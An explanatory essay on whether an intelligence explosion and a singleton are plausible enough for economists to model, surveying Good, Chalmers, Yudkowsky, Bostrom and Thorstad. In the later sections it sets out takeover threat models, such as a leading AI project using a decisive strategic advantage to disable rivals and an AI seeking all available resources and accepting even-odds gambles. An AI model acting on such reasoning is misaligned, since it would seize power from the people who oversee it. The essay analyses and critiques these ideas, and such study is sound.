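# Whether an intelligence explosion and a singleton are plausible enough for economists to model

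## What an intelligence explosion, a singularity and a singleton are

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability, caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, and some of them think that whoever leads it could become a singleton. For decades, mostly computer scientists, philosophers and novelists discussed these ideas, and economists took them up later. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, called the singularity, a closely related idea, "still science fiction" but thought it worth economists' time. By 2026 some economists were writing growth models of an explosion and putting numbers into them. Whether that work makes sense depends on three questions that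 writers often conflate: whether an explosion could happen, whether a singleton would follow, and whether either is worth modelling.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that such machines would then design all later ones.

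Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often cut that condition from the quotation. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

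Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A better designer can make a better machine, but Good does not show how much better, or how soon. Suppose each improvement makes possible another half as large. The total gain then never exceeds twice the first improvement, so progress levels off even though every machine designs a better one. If each improvement instead leads to a slightly larger one, the gains compound.

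In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. He called the corresponding outcomes for AI an intelligence "fizzle" (k below one), "combustion" (k slightly above one) and "explosion" (k well above one). His example also shows that delays in the feedback loop slow growth. In the first man-made reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

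Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the process in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then help more. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three ways this could happen, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. Improving software has the shortest delay, because a developer only has to train a new model, and expanding chip production has the longest, because someone has to build factories. If the software feedback loop were too weak to drive an intelligence explosion alone, the other two might still help produce one, but more slowly.

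### Three senses of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its best-known name, the singularity. He dates his first use of the idea in print to a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, according to his list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. There he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain.

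Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought prediction would fail at "a point where our models must be discarded". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the superhuman intellect was essential.

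The word "singularity" has since acquired many meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, some of which conflict. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky observed that anyone who extends the smooth trend in computing power to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims no longer use the term much. Economists still do, in three senses that need separating.

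In the first, a singularity is a jump in machine intelligence, which is to say Good's intelligence explosion.

In the second sense, a singularity is a jump in economic growth. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply as ever faster improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. Such a jump does not require a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, so that buying more computers amounts to hiring additional skilled workers. In the model, the world economy then doubles every few months, though no agent is smarter than an existing human. Machines might also far surpass people at research while slow construction, scarce materials or regulation kept the growth of output modest.

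The third sense is mathematical. In a finite-time singularity, some quantity in a model reaches infinity at a definite date. Economists distinguish two types of growth explosion, which Trammell and Korinek set out in their survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

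Hardly anyone expects intelligence or growth to become literally infinite. Sandberg complains that using the word "singularity" for so many different claims has led people to dismiss the entire subject as unphysical, when most of those claims involve no infinity. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, also mixes all three senses of the word when it describes singularities as featuring unbounded machine intelligence, unbounded growth, or both, in finite time. It is clearer to use "technological singularity" loosely for the break in history that an intelligence explosion is supposed to cause, and "finite-time singularity" for the strict case, in which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

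### What a singleton is

The term "singleton" concerns who is in charge, unlike any of these senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. His definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) requires a single agency at the top and two powers. A singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

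The definition is broad on purpose. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no one could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts a universal, self-enforcing moral code, if it coordinated behaviour well enough across world society. A singleton may contain many independent people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as how to stop an arms race.

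A singleton need not be a tyranny or a machine, so evidence that one is coming would not show how people would live under it. It also need not come from AI. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but a breakthrough in AI is only one of the paths he describes. Naudé uses the word more narrowly, for a single superintelligent AI that dominates the planet, so a reader can easily mistake a claim about one kind of singleton for a claim about the other.

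### A chain of four claims

Today's AI could lead to a singleton through an intelligence explosion in four steps: AI automates AI research, progress in AI then accelerates, one actor pulls away from the rest, and its lead becomes lasting control.

Each of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones happen. AI systems might write nearly all of a laboratory's code and run nearly all its experiments but still need people for the rest, such as choosing which problems to pursue. Those people would then limit the laboratory's pace. Even if automation is complete, progress will not speed up if discoveries become harder to make as fast as the automated researchers multiply. Progress might also accelerate everywhere at once, with ideas leaking between firms and countries and no one far ahead. Sandberg therefore distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off, from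 a global one, in which the whole economy does. Finally, an actor might pull well ahead and still fail to dominate, because its rivals have nuclear weapons or because they catch up a year later. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Bostrom's note explains that the holder could make such a lead last by using superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter to its own security.

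The links deserve separate treatment because someone can find each one fairly likely and still think the final outcome improbable. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the full chain would hold about 41% of the time. At 50% each, it would hold about 6% of the time. These percentages are invented, and a singleton could also arrive by other routes.

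Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) divide the argument differently and defend three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Someone could accept all three claims and still expect many powers to coexist rather than a single winner.

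### Elasticities and the production of ideas

Economists have most to offer on the first two links, and they discuss them in a vocabulary that needs some explanation.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and makes 0.4% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.4.

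The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. For example, if a research process gives equal weight to computing and human work, with an elasticity of one half, and human work is fixed, ten times as much computing raises output by about 82%. A million times as much does not quite double it. If the elasticity were exactly one, output would have no ceiling, and the same millionfold increase in computing would raise it a thousandfold.

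Aghion and colleagues call the first kind of process a "weak link" production function, because essential tasks that are hard to improve limit total output. Charles Jones gives an example in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than people had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. For Nordhaus, the key question about an economic singularity is also how easily information and the economy's conventional inputs can substitute for each other.

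The remaining tool is the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Call the level of technology A. In a simple version with research effort held constant,

change in A per year = 0.1 × Aᵖ

The number 0.1 sets the initial pace and includes the effect of research effort, which is held fixed. The exponent p is an elasticity. When A is 1% higher, the absolute increase in A per unit of time is about p% larger. Past discoveries can speed up research by providing better tools or slow it down by using up the easy finds, and p measures the net effect.

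Start at A = 1. Whatever the value of p, technology at first grows by 10% a year. After that the paths separate.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, technology keeps improving forever, but its growth rate falls from 10% a year to 5% by year 20. With p = 1, the rate stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p = 1.5, the rate rises to 20% in year 10 and 200% in year 19, and the equation has a finite-time singularity in year 20. After five years, an observer with imperfect data could hardly tell the three cases apart.

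Automating research matters because it can change p. Suppose p is 0.5 when a fixed number of people do the research. Their effort is a constant, included in the 0.1. If AI takes over all the research, so that doubling A doubles research effort, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort, then effort contributes another factor of A. This raises p from 0.5 to 1.5 and moves the economy from the first column of the table to the last. But if the elasticity of discoveries with respect to effort is only 0.4, p rises to 0.9 and there is no explosion. And if some research tasks still need people and the elasticity of substitution is below one, effort cannot keep pace with A. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the same opposition between diminishing returns, which slow growth, and recursive self-improvement, which speeds it up.

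Sandberg argues that the infinity in the last column is no reason to reject the equation, because no one needs such a simple equation to hold for all time. This answers an argument by growth theorists that only p = 1 is acceptable. They object that knowledge would become infinite at a finite future date if p were above one, which is impossible, and would have started from nothing at a finite past date if p were below one (twenty years before the start of the example, when p = 0.5). Sandberg replies that the equation may describe growth well for a while and then stop applying when some limit that the modeller left out begins to bind. If this happens in year 19 of the example, technology has still improved a hundredfold since year 10, which most people would call an explosion.

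### What "plausible enough to model" could mean

People disagree about what makes an intelligence explosion "plausible" enough to model. By the strictest standard, it must be likely, so an economist who gives it a 2% chance should work on something else.

Under a looser standard, a scenario is worth modelling if it is possible and the stakes are high. Governments plan for floods on that basis. Naudé adopts something close to this view but is uneasy about it because it invites what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of payment seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Anyone who uses high stakes to justify modelling a scenario therefore has to say how small a chance is too small to count.

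Others ask whether the idea can be stated in measurable terms. Davidson and colleagues treat the intelligence explosion as "a question of parameters", among them the returns to research effort and the share of tasks that AI performs. An economist can study these parameters without believing that an intelligence explosion will happen, since finding that p is 0.7 would be as much of a result as finding that it is 1.3. It is much harder to say what one would measure for a singleton.

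## The view that an explosion is likely and would produce a singleton

People who expect an explosion and then a singleton mostly draw on three authors. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He did not argue that a singleton would follow. Yudkowsky asked how much a self-improving system would gain from each improvement. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a quick rise in AI's abilities could leave one project in charge of the world.

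### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers set out his argument in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Once there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Good's or Vinge's. He estimated that human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

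Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research, or a machine's decision not to build a successor. The argument still has content under this condition, because if AI research turned out to be too hard for even very clever machines, that would not count as a defeater and one of the premises would be false. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to develop advanced AI first.

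Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be a human-level AI. The first two of these claims are empirical. The third is true by definition because he measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the emulation would be conscious. The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) moved this argument into a supporting role after Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a selection problem. Any species able to ask how easily evolution produces intelligence will find that evolution produced its own, even if that took extraordinary luck.

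The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because emulating a brain more accurately does not make it cleverer. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, the second premise follows by definition, so the only empirical question is whether it will. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which favours Chalmers on this question. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small extension, from human level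 to somewhat above it.

### Whether better designers make proportionally better designs

The third premise requires a much stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

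"10% more intelligent" means nothing without a scale, and Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also shows that the argument can work without any notion of intelligence if two conditions hold. First, some ability must amplify itself, as programming might if better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. Second, that ability must go along with others that people care about, such as doing science or, on his own list, taking over the world. The logic is sound, but both conditions are empirical, and the second matters a great deal for a singleton because a system might become vastly better at programming and only a little better at winning wars.

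Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly with an analogy. The difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is modest on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This suggests that small differences among designers can have large effects, but it does not show whether the next, more capable designer could make a similar leap. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument. In his reply to 26 commentaries, he called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody that a teacher had put to him, in which a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, could train even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would accept that, since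 the capacity of pupils' brains presumably sets a limit. Someone who accepts Good's version has to explain why AI design has no similar limit nearby.

Chalmers argues that even if returns do diminish, machines could also get faster. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the designers themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite. Even so, Chalmers points out, a machine that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

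### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. A system that gets better at thinking can invest the gain in further improvement, by finding better algorithms or by earning money to buy more computers. He calls the payoff the return on cognitive reinvestment. He used a nuclear reactor to explain the idea, but he thinks economics fits the subject better than physics does, because a rational agent, unlike the uranium in a reactor, looks for the easiest way around whatever is blocking it.

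Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a general speedup of the economy, such as the one in Hanson's model of emulated workers. He wants to know what happens when smarter designers produce still smarter designers, and in 2013 he thought that no one had modelled this formally. An economic model that only adds more researchers of human ability may show growth speeding up or slowing down, but either result leaves his thesis largely untested.

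He fairly states the opposing case that many problems amount to searching a space of possibilities that grows exponentially, so each equal step forward may need several times the effort of the one before. Suppose w units of work yield log₁₀(w) units of improvement. A thousand units of work then yield 3 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 3 raises the yield to about 3.001, and further reinvestment hardly changes it.

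Even with good data, the choice of scale can decide whether returns to computing power look poor or healthy. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, which can look like diminishing returns. But an equal gap in Elo means an equal chance of winning, wherever on the scale the two players stand. Judged by win rates, the returns look healthy, because each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor, the new program beats its predecessor about as reliably as the predecessor beat the one before. Chess algorithms had also recently improved much faster than the hardware.

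Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, natural selection should have needed far longer for each step up. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this to mean that larger and better brains kept bringing benefits without exponentially more selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but says a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

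He adds that the gains from agriculture, science and computers all compounded, but people have never been able to use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than that of human societies. This second point seems stronger than the first because it identifies a feedback loop that history lacked, but it does not show how strong the loop would be. The evolutionary record is meant to help estimate that strength, but it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers improving software may find the later steps easier or much harder.

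Yudkowsky also deliberately sets aside whether an AI would want to improve itself as fast as possible and whether governments could stop it. He had seen people argue that there would be no explosion because regulators would prevent it, and then that regulators were unnecessary because there would be no explosion.

### Bostrom's formula for the speed of the rise

Bostrom put the same considerations into one line:

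rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the book, describes the formula relating them as true by definition, so the empirical questions are all about how the two quantities change.

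If developers supply 20 units of effort a year to a system at level 100, and its recalcitrance is 2, the system gains 10 points a year. If they double their effort and the recalcitrance halves, it gains 40. Bostrom expected effort to rise sharply once a system reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. The system might then reach what he called the crossover, the point beyond which it supplies most of the effort itself.

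Suppose that after the crossover the system supplies all the effort, and that this effort is proportional to its level. It again starts at level 100, with 20 units of effort and a recalcitrance of 2. If recalcitrance doubles whenever the level doubles, the system still gains only 10 points a year and reaches 190 after nine years. If recalcitrance is constant, the system grows exponentially and reaches about 246 in the same time. If recalcitrance halves whenever the level doubles, it reaches 1,000 after nine years and infinity after ten. This is the same equation as the idea production function in the previous section, with the exponent p equal to 0, 1 and 2 in the three cases respectively.

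Bostrom's own example uses falling recalcitrance. After the crossover, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months takes 7.5 months to double again. Its capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* stresses that Bostrom meant such equations "for illustration only" and did not think intelligence was a single number or could be infinite.

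Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might fall around human level. A system might have everything in place except one insight, and so improve quickly once someone found it. There might be a lot of spare computing power to run copies of the system. A system that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, could absorb a national library in weeks. This last reason is weaker now. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Today's language models do learn from vast amounts of text long before they match people at everything, so the gain from reading cannot arrive all at once when they reach human level.

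The same guide reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps and finds the case weaker than he did. It regards one step as especially doubtful, the claim that a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance would either produce explosive growth before the crossover or mean that the crossover was close. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster, its staff would save about 0.05% of their working time, because they spend only a few minutes a day searching. Google is therefore nowhere near the crossover, even though it uses its own product. An AI that did a laboratory's research would be much closer, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the automation of AI research. The argument also requires that recalcitrance not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence, and Bostrom conceded that nobody knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the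 singularity hypothesis*, criticizes both Chalmers and Bostrom for relying on growth assumptions that he considers scientifically implausible.

### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom's next step compares how long the rise from human level to superintelligence would take with how far ahead the leading project would be. To estimate the lead, he looked at six military and space technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union developed. The gaps ranged from about one month for putting a person into space to about five years for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was about four years. If the rise took days, a project with a lead of even one month would finish it before the second began its own, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

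Suppose, as an intermediate case, that the rise takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and that one project is six months ahead of another. Their rises overlap, but the leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Because progress is fastest near the end, a constant six-month lead becomes an enormous gap in ability. Bostrom thought this could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable the other projects.

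He accepted that rivals usually narrow the gap by copying the leader. But he thought copying might fail when the gap was large, because followers might not understand what the leader was doing or might lack the equipment to do the same. An AI project could also keep secrets better than companies and governments, which leak partly because the people in them have their own interests. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests.

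These claims are empirical. The record of earlier races gives an idea of typical leads, but it does not show that a lead in machine intelligence would turn into control over armies, factories and governments, and none of the six technologies gave either side world domination. Yet many people now take that possibility for granted. According to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, the argument that the United States must build powerful AI before China does assumes that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, although people who make the argument rarely use the term.

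A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom answers that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. One is caution about large bets. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because they would lose more wellbeing from ruin than they would gain from twice the wealth. A machine that valued every extra unit of resources equally would take the bet if its chance of winning were slightly above half.

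Yudkowsky expects capable agents with very different aims to seek matter and energy, because having more of them makes nearly any goal easier to reach. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a use for the whole planet. He concludes that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future of intelligent life from Earth.

Resources help with most goals almost by definition. The claim that the leading AI will pursue some goal without limit and accept even odds of destruction is empirical, because it depends on how developers build and train the AI. The argument is also much weaker if people stay in control of the AI, since a government or company with a decisive lead would still have cautious leaders, laws and internal disputes. It might use its advantage anyway, but Bostrom's point about machines is no reason to expect it to.

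### A singleton without an explosion

Bostrom had other reasons for expecting a singleton, which predate his analysis of takeoff speeds. His singleton hypothesis says that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He began with a historical trend. People have lived in bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have regional alliances and international institutions, and he thought that extending this trend pointed to a single agency at the top.

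He also expected demand for a singleton to grow. Separate powers may be unable to stop arms races, or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone wants. If these problems worsened, support for a singleton could build gradually, or suddenly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could also help a singleton form, though he noted that cryptography might make central control harder. If one did form, the same security technologies might let it suppress every internal challenge and last indefinitely.

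These reasons would hold even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, so they do little to show that one will happen. The historical trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because at world level it has gone no further than the United Nations, which cannot tax people or overrule its strongest members. And because the hypothesis is only that a singleton will form "eventually", it could be true without mattering to any forecast an economist might make.

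### How the view has changed since 2014

Many of those who still expect an intelligence explosion now describe a slower one. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that early discussions were about whether AI could improve itself overnight, a scenario often called "foom", but that few people now think this plausible. Experiments and training runs take time, however clever the researcher, so the article predicts that the process would take months. It cites a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, who thought that one year would most likely bring three years' worth of AI progress and could bring ten.

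Three years of progress in one year would still have a large effect. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at recent rates, a company that began with 10 million digital workers could run about 270 million on the same chips a year later, and each would also be more capable.

The central premise has also changed form. Chalmers asked whether more intelligent designers make proportionally more intelligent machines, which nobody knew how to measure. The newer question is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. Researchers can estimate this from past data, and 80,000 Hours says the estimates so far are consistent with either answer.

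Supporters also rely less on software alone. The article describes two camps. The first, which tends to come from mathematics, philosophy and computer science, expects a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, after which chips and robots drive further growth. The second, which tends to come from economics, expects little from software and thinks that growing production of chips and robots will speed everything up over 5 to 20 years. The second camp's scenario could transform the world without a sudden leap in intelligence.

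The slower timetable matters most for the singleton claim. Bostrom calls a rise that takes months a moderate takeoff, and he thought one could easily involve either a single project or several at once. 80,000 Hours warns that one company could end up with 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's entire scientific community, and that power could become dangerously concentrated, but it does not predict a singleton. Someone who no longer expects an overnight explosion can still argue for a single winner, but now needs evidence about how far ahead the leader is and how quickly its rivals can copy it. Those questions hardly mattered when the rise was supposed to take a weekend.

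## The view that an explosion is improbable

Someone can accept that machines will match people and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He rejects the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly go far beyond that level. His paper is the fullest statement of this doubt. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, though he expects some disagreement.

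### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as three claims. First, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows as they improve themselves. Second, this growth accelerates for a sustained period. Third, it continues until there is a break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people determining humanity's future.

Steady exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising, as in Bostrom's example where capability becomes infinite after 18 months.

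Thorstad emphasizes the word "sustained" because many things grow fast for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite in 2026. There are now about 8 billion people, and the United Nations has projected a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100. According to Naudé, growth slowed because people wanted fewer children as living standards rose, a change the model left out.

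The definition is demanding. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad cites, set the minimum at a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. The hypothesis might be false even if AI research made ten years' progress in one year and then slowed down, although many people who expect an explosion would feel vindicated.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the standard of evidence for extraordinary claims. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is unlikely before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of 1%, and then finds evidence 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should end at only about 17%. It is therefore not enough to show that long periods of very fast growth are physically possible.

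The rule is sound, but the low starting probability needs a defence. Very few things have grown at an accelerating rate for long, which supports a low probability. But no earlier technology could take over the research needed to improve it, and Thorstad himself notes that on leading theories of economic growth, rapid AI-driven technological progress leads to runaway growth. If the low probability comes instead from his other four reasons, this reason adds nothing to them.

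### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than 40 US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

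The best-known evidence concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and research productivity falling in various industries, products and firms. Thorstad expects productivity to fall in AI research too, even if machines do it, because any researcher runs out of easy discoveries.

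Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. It is hardly surprising that a step that much larger takes more researchers, about 25 times as many by the comment's figure.

Whether ideas get "harder" to find depends on whether one counts doublings or equal steps. Self-improvement depends on whether each advance adds more research effort than the next one requires. The 18-fold rise in research effort from 1971 to 2014 covers about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose AI does all the research on chips, and doubling their density doubles the research it can do. Effort then grows by 100% while the requirement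 grows by 14%, so the next doubling takes only 57% as long. After ten doublings, the next one requires nearly four times the original effort, but the AI can supply a thousand times as much.

Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but in this example research effort compounds faster. The example favors acceleration because it leaves out factories, slow experiments and every task that still needs a person. If each doubling took two and a half times as much effort as the last, progress would slow down even with AI doing all the work. But falling productivity on the scale that Bloom and colleagues found does not rule out acceleration.

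### Bottlenecks

The example leaves out what Thorstad calls bottlenecks, single obstacles that hold back a whole process. In an illustration he takes from Aghion and colleagues, a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that someone can speed up and the rest on a step that nobody can, so it will never run more than ten times as fast.

He sees possible bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so today's versions may already be near the best achievable. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate and distribute a lot of energy. He accepts that all of this could go faster, but not that every part could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

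Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. His own illustration supports a weaker claim, since a program whose fixed step takes a tenth of the running time can still get up to ten times faster before it levels off. A laboratory that worked ten times as fast would do a decade's research in a year. If the fixed step took half the time, the maximum speedup would be twofold. The argument therefore requires an estimate of how much of AI research nobody can speed up, as well as evidence that a bottleneck exists.

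### Physical and financial limits

Thorstad uses the expected end of Moore's law as an example of how progress runs into limits. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and overheats the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects begin to interfere. He expects any route to better AI to eventually meet similar obstacles.

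Naudé applies an energy calculation from the physicist Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* to the economy as a whole. World energy use has grown by roughly 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, it would rise from today's 18 terawatts (trillion watts) to about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. It would equal the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth in just over 400 years, and the Sun's total output in 1,300 years.

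Waste heat would be a problem before then. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy therefore sets

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = radiated heat

where radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. He adds a fixed allowance for greenhouse gases. On his figures, the surface reaches the boiling point of water when energy use is roughly 15,000 times today's, which at 2.3% a year also takes just over 400 years. Murphy means this as an illustration of how absurd the extrapolation is. He expects energy growth to stop much sooner.

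Naudé applies the calculation to an economy that doubles every month, as in Hanson's model of emulated workers, but is so efficient that its energy use still grows by only 2.3% a year. This economy would reach the same limits on the same dates, so he concludes that the acceleration would be temporary.

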